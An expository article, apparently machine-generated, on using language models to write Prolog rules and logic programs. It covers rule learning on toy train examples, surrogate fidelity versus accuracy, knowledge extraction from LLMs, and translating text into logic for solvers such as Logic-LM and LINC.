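# Using language models to write logic rules that explain black-box behaviour

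## Logic programs, black boxes and surrogate models

A logic program is a set of facts and if-then rules from which a computer derives conclusions. Prolog is the best-known language for writing one. A large language model can write short Prolog programs that define a concept or state the rule behind a set of existing decisions. Sometimes those decisions come from a black box, a system whose answers people can observe but whose workings they cannot read directly, such as a neural network that grades loan applications or another language model. If a short program gives the same answers as the black box, a person can read it rule by rule, run it on a new case, and correct any rule that is wrong.

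It is harder to determine whether the program explains the black box or only matches its outputs. The answer depends on a few ideas that are older than language models, most of them from logic programming and early attempts to understand neural networks.

### Facts, rules and queries

Researchers have long used a toy problem about trains to study rule learning. Ryszard Michalski introduced it in 1980 with five eastbound and five westbound trains (Helff, Stammer and colleagues, 2023, *V-LoL*). The task is to find a rule about the cars that separates the two groups. A smaller version has six trains.

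| Train | Cars | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| t1 | red short | eastbound |
| t2 | red short, blue long | eastbound |
| t3 | red short, green long | eastbound |
| t4 | red long | westbound |
| t5 | blue short | westbound |
| t6 | red long, blue short | westbound |

In Prolog, the description of t6 takes six facts:

```
has_car(t6, c8).   colour(c8, red).    len(c8, long).
has_car(t6, c9).   colour(c9, blue).   len(c9, short).
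```

Each fact ends with a full stop. The words `has_car`, `colour` and `len` are predicates, which name properties or relations, and the names in brackets are the things they apply to. With nine cars, the whole table comes to 27 facts, not counting the directions. *SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that generates reasoning tasks for language models using nearly the same vocabulary, with further predicates for roofs, wheels and loads.

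A rule has a conclusion on the left and conditions on the right:

```
eastbound(T) :-
    has_car(T, C),
    colour(C, red),
    len(C, short).
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". T and C are variables, which start with a capital letter in Prolog. The rule applies to every train T, but C appears only in the conditions, so one suitable car is enough. In English, a train is eastbound if at least one of its cars is both red and short. The directions in the table follow this rule. Facts and rules are both called clauses.

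It matters that the same C appears three times. Suppose a programmer brings in a further variable, D:

```
eastbound(T) :-
    has_car(T, C), colour(C, red),
    has_car(T, D), len(D, short).
```

Now a train passes if it has a red car and a short car, whether or not they are the same car. Train t1 still passes, because C and D can both stand for its only car. But t6 also passes, because one of its cars is red and the other is short.

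A user runs a program by giving it a query, such as `?- eastbound(t6).` With the first rule loaded, Prolog sets T to t6 and looks for a car. It finds c8, confirms that c8 is red, and finds no fact that makes c8 short. So it backs up and tries c9, which is not red. No cars remain, so the answer is false. For t2, the answer is true because the short red car meets both conditions.

Prolog is checking entailment here. A program entails a statement if the statement is true in every situation in which all the program's clauses are true. Cropper and Dumančić (2022) define this precisely in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*. They take every variable-free statement that can be built from the names in the program, and consider the different ways of marking some true and the rest false. A marking satisfies a rule if, whatever names replace the variables, the conclusion is true whenever the conditions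 are. If a program contains no negation, there is one smallest marking that satisfies all of it, and the program entails exactly the statements that this marking makes true. For the trains with the first rule, these are the 27 facts plus `eastbound(t1)`, `eastbound(t2)` and `eastbound(t3)`.

Strictly speaking, then, the program does not entail that t6 is eastbound, which is weaker than entailing that it is not. Prolog bridges the gap with the closed-world assumption: whatever it cannot derive counts as false. The assumption lets a programmer write negative conditions, with the sign `\+`:

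```
westbound(T) :- train(T), \+ eastbound(T).
```

Given six more facts, `train(t1)` to `train(t6)`, Prolog derives that t4, t5 and t6 are westbound because it tries and fails to derive that they are eastbound. If we then add facts that give t4 a short red car, Prolog no longer derives `westbound(t4)`. Only programs with negation can lose conclusions when facts are added.

The assumption is convenient, but it can cause errors when a language model has supplied the facts. If the model misses `colour(c2, red)` in a description of t2, Prolog will classify t2 as westbound without warning. If no clause defines a predicate at all, however, SWI-Prolog, a common version of the language, raises an error instead of returning false. The prompt in *PrologMCP* (2026), an interface through which language models call Prolog, therefore includes an instruction to declare any predicate that occurs only under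 `\+` and has no clauses.

Prolog differs from pure logic. Cropper and Dumančić point out that the order of clauses can change how a program runs and what it returns, and that some queries never finish. Datalog, a smaller language, avoids endless queries by leaving out lists and other nested terms and by requiring every variable in a conclusion to also appear in the conditions. The eastbound rules above count as Datalog.

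### Learning a rule from examples

So far the rule was known. Inductive logic programming (ILP) is the branch of machine learning that starts without it. Cropper and Dumančić define the task by three sets. B is the background knowledge, here the 27 facts. E+ holds the positive examples, `eastbound(t1)` to `eastbound(t3)`, and E− the negative ones, `eastbound(t4)` to `eastbound(t6)`. The learner has to find a hypothesis H, a set of clauses, such that:

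- B ∪ H ⊨ e for every e in E+ (H is complete)
- B ∪ H ⊭ e for every e in E− (H is consistent)

The sign ⊨ means "entails", and ∪ combines two sets of clauses. *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) adds the condition that B must not entail the positive examples by itself, since otherwise there is nothing to learn.

Five candidates for the trains fare as follows.

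| Eastbound if the train has... | Trains it makes eastbound | Complete | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| a red car | t1, t2, t3, t4, t6 | yes | no |
| a short car | t1, t2, t3, t5, t6 | yes | no |
| a red car and a short car, perhaps different | t1, t2, t3, t6 | yes | no |
| a red short car and also a long car | t2, t3 | no | yes |
| a single car both red and short | t1, t2, t3 | yes | yes |

Without t6 in the data, the third candidate would have passed too.

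Real examples are often mislabelled, so most ILP systems accept hypotheses with imperfect scores. By default, Aleph, an established ILP system, scores a hypothesis by the number of positive examples it entails minus the number of negative ones. The third candidate scores 3 − 1 = 2 and the last scores 3. Helff and colleagues also compute the share of examples that a hypothesis classifies correctly, which is 5/6 for the third candidate and 1 for the last.

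Usually more than one hypothesis is complete and consistent. The checker that Helff and colleagues built runs each candidate in Prolog and accepts any that meets both conditions, even if it looks nothing like the rule that generated the labels, though their prompt asks for the shortest. The three facts `eastbound(t1)`, `eastbound(t2)` and `eastbound(t3)` also meet both conditions, but they do not help classify a seventh train. ILP systems therefore set a language bias before they search, which limits the predicates and clause forms a hypothesis may use. These limits can be too tight. Trains t1 and t4 each consist of one red car and differ only in the car's length, so if the bias leaves out `len`, no general rule can tell them apart.

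### Surrogates, fidelity and accuracy

The labels in this definition don't have to be correct. If they are a black box's answers, the same procedure produces a surrogate, a readable model fitted to those answers. The surrogate's fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the black box, right or wrong, and its accuracy is how often its answer is correct.

Suppose a black box has learned to call a train eastbound whenever it sees a red car, and pays no attention to length. It is right about t1, t2, t3 and t5 and wrong about t4 and t6. Three of the rules from before can now compete as surrogates:

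| Eastbound if the train has... | Fidelity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| a red car | 6/6 | 4/6 |
| a red car and a short car, perhaps different | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| a single car both red and short | 4/6 | 6/6 |

The rule that classifies every train correctly describes the box worst. Someone who wants to know why the box misjudged t4 needs the rule in the top row, including its errors. *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) likewise distinguishes extracting rules to mimic a black box from extracting them to get a readable model that predicts well, and the choice between these aims determines which score to report.

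A fidelity figure can also flatter. The box calls five of the six trains eastbound, so the empty rule "every train is eastbound" agrees with it 5 times out of 6, exactly as often as the rule in the middle row. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, mentions one remedy for lopsided data, which is to compute fidelity separately for each class. The empty rule then gets 5/5 on the trains that the box calls eastbound and 0/1 on the rest. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, has another, a skill score that compares the surrogate with some simple reference predictor:

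skill = 1 − D(surrogate) / D(reference)

D is the average squared difference from the black box's output. For yes-or-no answers, D is the share of disagreements. With the empty rule as the reference, D(reference) is 1/6, and the three rules in the table score 1, 0 and −1.

How well a surrogate appears to match the black box also depends on where the match is measured. Burger trained a small neural network on points in a plane, picked 50 inputs on which it was nearly undecided, and fitted a simple surrogate around each. The mean squared disagreement between the surrogates and the network was 0.0536 across the whole neighbourhood of these inputs, but 0.1094 close to the inputs themselves, which the surrogates were supposed to explain.

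Researchers were extracting rules from neural networks before they used language models to write them. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, by Craven and Shavlik, cites such work from as early as 1988, and by 1995 there was enough of it for a *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*. Craven and Shavlik's own algorithm, TREPAN, treats the network purely as a black box. It generates inputs, collects the network's answers, and grows a decision tree (a branching series of tests) from them. On a set of heart-disease records, the network was right 84.5% of the time and the extracted tree 81.8%, and the two agreed on 94.1% of cases. A tree that a standard algorithm, C4.5, grew directly from the records was right only 71.0% of the time, so in this instance extracting the tree from the network made it more accurate. On a set of DNA sequences, the extracted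 tree matched the correct answers more often (87.6%) than it matched the network's answers (85.7%).

In *Programs as Black-Box Explanations*, Singh, Ribeiro and Guestrin (2016) later moved from trees to programs, proposing short programs as explanations of single predictions. Each program is chosen to minimise the sum of its disagreement with the black box near that input and a penalty for complexity. Their prototype found some readable programs by random search. But its small language had no variables, so it couldn't directly express "some car is both red and short", which takes three conditions in Prolog.

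### A clause about a text, the world or a model

The form of a clause does not show what it describes, which causes much confusion. Suppose a railway handbook contains the sentence "A train with a red car and a short car goes east", and someone asks a language model for a clause. They might want a translation of the sentence, a rule for which trains really go east, or a rule for when the black box answers "eastbound". For the six trains, each request has a different correct answer. The translation is the rule with two car variables, the true rule requires one car that is both red and short, and the black box follows the rule that mentions only red cars.

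A translation has to match the meaning of the text. Checking it against trains cannot show whether it does, since a faithful translation of a false sentence is also false. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) tests whether the formula is logically equivalent to at least one admissible reading of the sentence. Ordinary sentences often have more than one reading. "Every student read a book" may mean that there is one book they all read, or that each read some book or other. The system derives the readings with a hand-built grammar of English, without a language model, and then uses a solver to check equivalence. It abstains when it cannot complete the analysis. A well-formed formula can still be a wrong translation, for example because it has lost a "not". If the grammar wrongly allows a reading, a wrong translation that matches that reading will pass the test.

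The test of a clause about a black box is its fidelity to the box, preferably on inputs not used to fit the clause. But even a clause that always agrees with the box may rely on different features. Suppose every short car in the data has two wheels and every long car has three. A rule about length and a rule about wheels will then give the same answers throughout the data, though the box may use only one of these features. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports a similar problem in a study of when open language models can stand in for closed ones. Two models that agreed in their predictions did not necessarily agree in their attributions, meaning how much each part of the input contributed to the answer.

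A clause about the world has to be tested against observations of the world, even when the black box is accurate and the surrogate matches it closely. Such a surrogate may not predict as well as the box, let alone describe the world correctly. In *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025), a neural network predicted medical insurance costs with an R² of 0.87 (R² is the share of the variation that a model accounts for, with 1 as the maximum). A linear surrogate matched the network's outputs with an R² of 0.92, but reached only 0.67 against the actual costs. An ordinary linear regression trained on the actual costs reached 0.78. The surrogate had evidently failed to capture what made the network more accurate than linear regression.

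Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, go further and argue that the inference would fail even if both matches were perfect. Checking the model against outcomes shows that it predicts them, and checking the explanation against the model shows what the model computes, but neither check tests how the outcomes come about. A model can track a phenomenon through correlations that play no part in producing it. Oh and Jin grant that tracking is enough for someone who only wants predictions. They object to claims about mechanism, and on that point the argument seems right. If a dispatcher sent trains east because of their cargo, and that cargo always travelled in short red cars, the red-short rule would be correct every time even though the cars' colour and length were not the reason for the dispatcher's choice. To find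 that out, someone would have to repaint a car or ask the dispatcher.

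## Asking a language model to write definitions of concepts

The six trains came with their facts already written down, but for most subjects someone has to collect the facts, which used to be the slow part of building a logic program. In the 1970s and 1980s, people who built expert systems (programs that give advice in a narrow field) got their clauses by questioning human specialists. A language model can draft clauses in minutes, either from a supplied text or from what it learned in training.

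### From a textbook chapter to a program

Longar, Novak and Grobelnik (2024), in *Creating Local World Models using LLMs*, started from textbooks. They aimed to build a "local world model", a small set of clauses describing the concepts and relations of one limited subject, which a teaching program could use to work out what a student should learn next.

They first split each text into parts of up to ten pages, cutting at chapter or section boundaries to keep related concepts together. They then gave each part to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, with a prompt in three pieces. The first piece asked the model to act as a teacher who had written the chapter and wanted to understand how a student would learn from it. The second listed the predicates to use:

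- `isConcept(A)`: A is a concept that the text teaches
- `isPrerequisiteOf(A, B)`: a student has to understand A before B
- `isSection(S)`: S is a section of the text

In the third piece, Longar and colleagues asked for the answer as a Prolog program. To join the programs, they reused the prompt and added an instruction to combine the parts, include all the concepts and relationships, and "Merge concepts from different sections where necessary". The merged program runs in SWI-Prolog, and they also drew it as a graph.

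Fixing the predicates in advance makes merging much easier. If one part used `requires` and another used `dependsOn`, a query would need extra rules to follow a chain from one part into the other. But these three predicates can't express much. The paper calls the output "definitions", yet `isConcept(matrix)` only lists "matrix" as a concept, without defining it. A definition in the fuller sense is a rule with conditions, like the one that classifies a train as eastbound if it has a short red car.

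Longar and colleagues tried the method on the preliminaries chapter of *Dive into Deep Learning* and the chapter of *Speech and Language Processing* that covers regular expressions (patterns for searching text), tokenization and edit distance. They compared the output with the books by hand for accuracy, completeness and consistency, but gave no scores.

For the deep learning chapter, the program correctly separated linear algebra, calculus and probability, but it left out vectors and matrices. It included matrix multiplication without connecting it to the basics of linear algebra. It also included gradient descent and backpropagation, which the chapter mentions only briefly. The graph has just 16 nodes, although the chapter has six sub-chapters.

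The second book is denser, and the model did worse on it. The model captured the core concepts of regular expressions but lost the order in which the book teaches them, and it kept only the most prominent concepts from the other sections. The choice of predicates may partly explain the lost order. None of the three predicates expresses that a book presents one topic before another, so they can capture the order only where one topic depends on the other.

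In rare cases, Longar and colleagues also had to correct inconsistent variable names by hand. Such errors can change a program's meaning, because a name that starts with a capital letter is treated as a variable. For example, the fact `isConcept(Matrix).` makes everything a concept, but it loads with only a warning.

### An example with a gap

Here is an invented example in the same style. The prompt is:

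```
Below is part of a textbook chapter. List the concepts it teaches
and what a student must understand before each one. Answer only
with Prolog facts, using these predicates:
  isSection(S)             S is a section of the text
  isConcept(A)             A is a concept taught in the text
  isPrerequisiteOf(A, B)   a student must understand A before B
```

Suppose the model answers for three parts of a book, and a second prompt merges the answers into this program:

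```
isSection(linear_algebra).
isSection(calculus).
isSection(optimization).

isConcept(matrix_multiplication).
isConcept(tensor_operations).
isConcept(derivative).
isConcept(chain_rule).
isConcept(gradient_descent).

isPrerequisiteOf(matrix_multiplication, tensor_operations).
isPrerequisiteOf(derivative, chain_rule).
isPrerequisiteOf(derivatives, gradient_descent).
```

It loads without errors, and every line looks reasonable. To find out where a student could begin, a teacher adds a rule that picks out concepts with no prerequisites (the underscore means "anything"):

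```
starting_point(B) :- isConcept(B), \+ isPrerequisiteOf(_, B).
```

The query `?- starting_point(B).` returns `matrix_multiplication` and `derivative`, so the program would send a student who has never seen a matrix to matrix multiplication. The model left out `matrix`, and under the closed-world assumption the program treats a concept whose prerequisites are missing the same as a concept that has none.

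Another query looks for names that appear as prerequisites but that no fact declares as a concept or section:

```
?- isPrerequisiteOf(A, _), \+ isConcept(A), \+ isSection(A).
A = derivatives.
```

The merge has left one concept under two names, `derivative` and `derivatives`. A teaching program that offers each concept once the student has mastered its prerequisites will never offer gradient descent, because gradient descent requires `derivatives`, which no lesson teaches.

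This kind of query can't find the missing concept `matrix`, because the name appears nowhere in the program. To find it, the teacher needs an outside list, such as the book's index. With the extra facts `indexed(matrix)`, `indexed(vector)` and `indexed(derivative)`, the query `?- indexed(X), \+ isConcept(X).` returns `matrix` and `vector`.

### Newer models and more careful merging

GPT-4o is old by now, and newer models write valid Prolog easily. In *Case study* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote programs and tests without difficulty from the English specifications in the first third of a well-known set of Prolog exercises. But a model working from a textbook has no such specifications, so it must also decide which concepts to write clauses for.

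Results on that second task are more modest. *Capture-Calibrate-Coach* (2026) describes a system that extracts concepts and prerequisites from course materials, and compares its output with annotations by three experts. The system scored about 75 out of 100 on concepts and 70.2 on prerequisites. The prerequisite score was 76.2 when the prompt included worked examples.

Merging has also become more careful. In *Detecting Knowledge Gaps from Conversational AI Interactions Using Curriculum Prerequisite Graphs* (2026), a course instructor used GPT-4 on 26 lesson files from a graduate AI course. The procedure merged near-identical topics, kept apart those that the textbook treats as distinct, and discarded any prerequisite that the model gave in both directions or left ambiguous. This left 54 topics and 47 prerequisite links. Connecting 54 topics takes at least 53 links, so the graph has at least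 seven separate pieces. The filtering may have made the links more reliable, but a student can't follow them from one piece to another.

The system in *Beyond Similarity* (2026) turns a document into condition–action rules in five steps. A language model marks the passages that contain instructions, breaks them into units with one condition and one action each, and writes each unit as a rule. It then compares pairs of rules that share a tag, merging duplicates, linking rules that overlap and flagging conflicts. The last step includes a check that every marked passage led to at least one rule. This would catch omissions that a single merging prompt could easily miss, but not passages that the model failed to mark.

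### Drawing on what the model has learned

Other researchers use no textbook and rely on what the model learned in training. In *Decompiling Language Models into Logic Programs* (2025), Dávila Quintero compares this to decompiling, which means recovering a readable source program from compiled code. On this view, training compiles knowledge into the network's weights, and suitable prompts can recover it as clauses.

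The paper offers small demonstrations rather than a benchmark. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 received four examples of messages that someone had read or skipped, with the author, thread, length and location of each. It replied with two rules, "skip if long" and "read if short", which fit all four examples. The prompt contained all the evidence, so this demonstrates learning from examples more than recall of stored knowledge.

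In another, Dávila Quintero gave DeepSeek V3 a set of rules from Australian tax law and asked for scenarios to test them. The rules were in Logical English, a restricted form of English that runs on Prolog. The model wrote six scenarios in ordinary English, then restated them using the sentence patterns of the rules. The restated facts were usable but incomplete. In the published example, a taxpayer called Alice owns some bitcoin and two digital collectibles. The version prepared for running includes the facts that the bitcoin is a cryptocurrency and that one of the collectibles is a gift, which were both missing from the model's answer.

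Dávila Quintero also warns against reading such output as reasoning. He trained a toy language model on three strings that look like Prolog proofs, and it gave a correct next character in 5 of 9 tests. In one test, it continued a string from its training data by producing `d` after a string ending in `a,b.`, which made it look as if it had derived d from a and b. Likewise, reading the rules a large model writes can't show whether its decisions follow them.

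*Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán and Puente, 2025) describes a larger-scale program that asks a language model for up to h concepts related to a topic, such as Plato, and for labelled relations among them. The program then repeats the request for each new concept, down to a depth of d. With h = 10 and d = 2, this takes up to 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 requests and produces about 3,000 facts for roughly $1.20. The program writes each concept and relation as a Prolog fact, removes duplicates, keeps the model's explanations as comments, and checks the syntax in SWI-Prolog.

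To measure accuracy, Garrido-Merchán and Puente generated files of nearly 300 lines on 25 topics in history, literature and philosophy. For each model, they checked ten random lines per file by hand, 250 in total. Claude Sonnet 3.7 made two errors (99.2% correct) and GPT-4.1 made one (99.6%). They also compared 76 facts from GPT-4.1 with Wikidata, a public database. The first comparison confirmed 36 facts and found 26 apparent conflicts, but 24 of these were correct facts matched to the wrong entry. A search for "Hamlet", for example, had found a 1948 film instead of the play. Excluding the 14 facts that Wikidata neither confirmed nor contradicted, 60 of 62 were correct.

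These figures probably overstate how well the method works. For every concept the model returns, the program adds one fact declaring it a concept and another relating it to the concept before it, and such facts are hard to get wrong. The checks also cover only what is in the files, so they don't show how much about Plato is missing. In another test, files on 25 other topics all loaded and answered the query `concept(X)` without errors, but a file with only one concept would also have passed.

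Almost everything in these files is a fact, even where the name suggests a rule. To Prolog, `implies(a, b)` is just a relation between two names. It can't conclude b from a until someone adds a rule such as `holds(B) :- implies(A, B), holds(A).`

*Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) found lower accuracy in a much larger audit. It examined 100 million facts that an earlier project had drawn from GPT-4.1 with a similar recursive method. Another language model checked samples against web search results and judged about 75% of the facts true. Both studies used GPT-4.1, so the difference presumably comes from the kinds of facts and how they were checked.

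Repeating the process doesn't give the same program. In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) extracted facts about ancient Babylon from GPT-4.1-mini ten times with identical settings. The runs produced similar numbers of facts, but any two shared on average only a third of their combined entity names. Two runs gave the same seven facts about the Celestial Bull, and the other eight gave none. With prompts in Italian, German or French, the process hadn't finished after 96 hours because it kept generating slight variations on existing names.

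Giordano and Razniewski keep only the facts that appear in at least three of the ten runs. This makes the result more stable, but it doesn't remove mistakes that the model makes consistently.

### Keeping the theory in English

In *From Models to Microtheories*, Weir, Mishra and colleagues (2024) also draw on the model's own knowledge but leave it in English sentences. A microtheory is a short list of general statements that together support the answers to questions about a topic. To build one, they ask GPT-4 for facts that would support the right answer to each of a set of exam questions. They discard statements about the particular people or objects in a question, remove paraphrases, and drop any sentence that another one implies. For 854 school science questions, this cut the pool from 20,561 sentences to 8,722.

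Next, an entailment engine tries to derive the right answers from the pool of sentences. It works like a theorem prover for English, using trained language models to check whether each step follows. More than half of the sentences never appear in any derivation. From the rest, Weir and colleagues select up to a fixed number that support as many answers as possible.

They then tested the results on new questions, with Wikipedia as a further source. The engine could derive 84% of the correct answers with Wikipedia alone, and adding the full pool of generated facts raised this to 92%. The full pool also raised its accuracy at choosing among the possible answers from 69.2% to 78%. A microtheory of 1,000 sentences raised this accuracy to 73%, about half the gain from the full pool, and smaller ones generally didn't help.

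Weir and colleagues also tried to measure completeness, which the Prolog projects judged by eye or not at all. Their measure, p-relevance, is the chance that a microtheory contains at least one sentence central to the right answer to a new question, as judged by GPT-4o. They estimate that reaching a p-relevance of 90% would take about 940 training questions in school science and 8,953 in medicine, where exams depend more on isolated facts. P-relevance overstates completeness, since one central sentence is often not enough to derive an answer.

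Formal clauses have the advantage that Prolog applies them exactly. The same query on the same program always gets the same answer, and a trace shows which clauses produced it. In a microtheory, by contrast, a trained model evaluates each step and can make mistakes.

But English keeps qualifications that are easily lost in a Prolog clause. According to one of the most-used sentences in the science microtheory, sedimentary rocks are "most often" formed by the compaction and cementation of sediment. The obvious clause, `formed_by(R, compaction) :- sedimentary(R).`, makes this true of every sedimentary rock. English also allows different wordings. A language model would easily treat "derivative" and "derivatives" as the same concept, while Prolog treats them as unrelated names.

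Tarau (2025), in *On LLM-generated Logic Programs and their Inference Execution Methods*, generates logic programs whose clauses are made of whole English phrases. Phrases with similar meanings are still separate terms, so in a program about the dangers of tailgating, what the program derives about "Increased accident risk" doesn't carry over to "Higher collision likelihood". Tarau therefore also experiments with soft matching, in which a query can match a stored sentence whose meaning is close enough. This brings back some of the flexibility of English, but someone has to choose the threshold for a match, and a near match can still be wrong.

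### Why a merged program can run and still be wrong

Prolog checks that clauses are well formed, and SWI-Prolog reports calls to predicates that don't exist. Neither check can find a missing fact, as the example with matrices showed, and neither can find a contradiction. Suppose two parts of a book lead to these two facts:

```
isPrerequisiteOf(backpropagation, automatic_differentiation).
isPrerequisiteOf(automatic_differentiation, backpropagation).
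```

No student could learn either topic first, yet Prolog accepts both facts. Indeed, a program made only of facts and rules without negation can never contradict itself. If every statement that can be built from its names is marked true, then every fact and rule is satisfied. A contradiction can only show up if someone states what must not happen. Tarau's system allows for constraints of the form `false :- ...`, and it reports a contradiction if all the conditions turn out to be true. In ordinary Prolog, an extra rule can do the same job:

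```
conflict(A, B) :- isPrerequisiteOf(A, B), isPrerequisiteOf(B, A).
```

This finds only loops of two. Finding longer loops requires a recursive rule, and in standard Prolog a simple recursive rule may run forever when it reaches a loop. Tarau avoids this by working forward from the facts and adding conclusions until nothing new appears.

Some gaps are easy to repair once the program is in formal clauses. Ghosh and colleagues found that only 16% of the spouse facts from GPT-4.1 also appeared in the other direction. When they asked the model for 100 of the missing ones, it gave the right name only 9% of the time. Two clauses supply them all:

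```
married(A, B) :- spouse(A, B).
married(A, B) :- spouse(B, A).
```

Errors in merging are harder to repair. In the same collection, an automatic step merged the relations "founder" and "founder of", which point in opposite directions, so the data no longer reliably show who founded what. *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) tries to prevent such errors among the names of things by having a model compare each new name with similar existing ones in context. In a hand-checked sample of 61 merges, 78% were correct. Most of the mistakes joined related but distinct things, such as the German word for "sun god" and the god Shamash.

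A more cautious setting raised the share of correct merges from 73% to 87%, but it left 1,104 entities for the topic of Babylon instead of 662, and many of them were duplicates. In a program about prerequisites, a wrong merge would give one concept the prerequisites of another, and a duplicate would break a chain, as `derivatives` did. Prolog would run in both cases without reporting an error.

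## Translating sentences into logic and running the result

The most common way to combine a language model with a logic engine is to have the model translate a short text and a question about it into Prolog or first-order logic. A solver, a program that draws conclusions by fixed rules, then derives the answer. If the solver rejects the translation, the model gets the error message and tries again.

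First-order logic is a larger language that includes Prolog's basic clauses. It has the symbols ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there is") and can express statements that a Prolog fact or rule cannot, such as "t7 or t8 is late, but nobody knows which".

### From English to a derivation

Suppose a railway's notes contain three sentences: "Every train that carries fish is refrigerated. Every refrigerated train leaves before noon. Train t7 carries cod." Someone asks whether t7 leaves before noon. A language model might write:

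```
refrigerated(T) :- carries(T, G), fish(G).
leaves_before_noon(T) :- refrigerated(T).
carries(t7, cod).
fish(cod).

?- leaves_before_noon(t7).
```

Prolog works backwards from the query. By the second rule, t7 leaves before noon if it is refrigerated, and by the first rule it is refrigerated if it carries some G that is a fish. The two facts supply G = cod, so the answer is true. Read forwards, these steps form a derivation:

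1. `carries(t7, cod)` and `fish(cod)` are given.
2. So `refrigerated(t7)`, by the first rule.
3. So `leaves_before_noon(t7)`, by the second rule.

The notes never mention that cod is a fish. The model added that clause from general knowledge, and without it the derivation fails.

In first-order logic, the second rule is ∀T (refrigerated(T) → leaves_before_noon(T)). A first-order prover tries to prove the conclusion, then its negation, and returns "uncertain" if both attempts fail, because it does not make the closed-world assumption. If the query is about a train t8 that the notes don't mention, Prolog would return false and the prover would return "uncertain".

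### Logic-LM and LINC

Two systems from 2023 set the pattern. Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *Logic-LM*, used a different target language and solver for each type of problem. They compared the results with asking the model for the answer directly and with chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning in English first. With GPT-4, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Dataset | Translated into | Solver | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Logic-LM |
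|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | Prolog-style rules | Pyke | 77.4 | 98.8 | 83.2 |
| ProofWriter | Prolog-style rules | Pyke | 52.7 | 68.1 | 79.7 |
| FOLIO | first-order logic | Prover9 | 69.1 | 70.6 | 78.9 |
| LogicalDeduction | constraints on positions | python-constraint | 71.3 | 75.3 | 87.6 |
| AR-LSAT | satisfiability problem | Z3 | 33.3 | 35.1 | 43.0 |

PrOntoQA and ProofWriter are computer-generated puzzles, experts wrote the stories in FOLIO, and AR-LSAT comes from the American law school admission test. When a translation didn't run, Logic-LM used chain of thought instead. Only 32.6% of GPT-4's translations ran on AR-LSAT, so most of the answers counted in Logic-LM's 43.0% accuracy there came from chain of thought rather than the solver.

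In *LINC*, Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023) had the model translate every problem into first-order logic for Prover9. The model translated each problem ten times, and they took the most frequent verdict. They did not send error messages back to the model. On ProofWriter, GPT-4 reached 98.3% this way, 26 points more than with chain of thought. On FOLIO, the benefit depended on the model. The small StarCoder+ scored 56.0%, up from 41.8% with chain of thought, and GPT-3.5 scored 62.6%, against 54.9% for the best alternative. GPT-4 scored 72.5%, against 75.3% with chain of thought, a difference that could easily be chance.

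Olausson and colleagues also had the models write the formulas and then answer without the prover. This generally worked no better than asking for the answer directly, so the gains came from the prover rather than from writing logic. The gains were largest where the deduction was long and the sentences simple, as in ProofWriter, whose problems average 18.8 premises compared with 5.3 in FOLIO.

These are old models, and the FOLIO results suggest that a solver helps a model less as the model's own reasoning improves. But even with a strong model, a solver provides a derivation in which each step follows by a fixed rule, which chain of thought doesn't.

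### Three ways a translation can fail

A translation can have a syntax error that stops it from running. It can also run but mean something different from the text, or translate every sentence correctly but lack a premise that the text leaves unstated.

The clause `refrigerated(T) :- carries(T, G), fish(G.` has a syntax error because it is missing a bracket. SWI-Prolog skips the clause and reports the line, which is usually enough for a model to repair it. Olausson and colleagues found syntax errors in 38% of StarCoder+'s translations, 24% of GPT-3.5's and 13% of GPT-4's. The most common error was using one name in incompatible ways, such as `Summer` as a predicate in `Summer(July4)` and as an object in `Loves(Alex, Summer)`. Prover9 rejects this, but Prolog would accept the equivalent clauses and treat the two uses as unrelated, so what counts as a syntax error depends partly on the language.

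For a mistranslation, suppose the second sentence of the notes had been "Only refrigerated trains leave before noon". The correct clause runs the other way:

```
refrigerated(T) :- leaves_before_noon(T).
```

If the model writes `leaves_before_noon(T) :- refrigerated(T).` as before, Prolog again derives in the same three steps that t7 leaves before noon. But the new sentence doesn't imply this, since it allows a refrigerated train to leave at midnight or at three in the afternoon. Prolog can't detect the mistake because it receives only the clauses, which correctly translate the original notes, and not the changed text.

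The same mistake appears in *Speaking in Words, Thinking in Logic* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2025), which describes a small model that translates text into first-order logic for Z3. One rule in the paper allows students to write a graduation thesis "only if" they have three computing certificates, but the formula printed beside it means "if", so everyone with the three certificates does a thesis. Z3 runs the formula without an error and correctly finds that it doesn't imply that a student with no certificates may write a thesis.

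The correct formula would give the same answer, so the test doesn't expose the error. Asking whether a student without certificates may write a thesis would expose it, because Z3 could prove that the student may not from the correct formula but not from the printed one.

Deleting `fish(cod)` from the first program shows the effect of a missing premise. The remaining clauses are all faithful translations, but the program can no longer derive that t7 leaves before noon. SWI-Prolog would at least report `fish` as undefined, but if the notes also mentioned that herring is a fish, the program would contain `fish(herring)` and Prolog would answer false. A first-order prover would return "uncertain", which is correct given the sentences alone but not given what their writer meant.

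In an example from Olausson and colleagues, a text says that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and that Harry read the book *Walden*. GPT-4's translation left out that Harry is a person, which the text takes for granted, and that *Walden* is a book, which the text mentions. Without these facts, Prover9 could not conclude that Harry gained knowledge.

Translations tend to lose information more than they add it, so the system's main mistake is answering "uncertain" when a conclusion is actually true or false. With GPT-4 on FOLIO, LINC answered "uncertain" 57% of the time, compared with 41% for chain of thought. When LINC answered true or false, it was right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for chain of thought, but it found only 60% of the conclusions that were true or false, compared with 75%.

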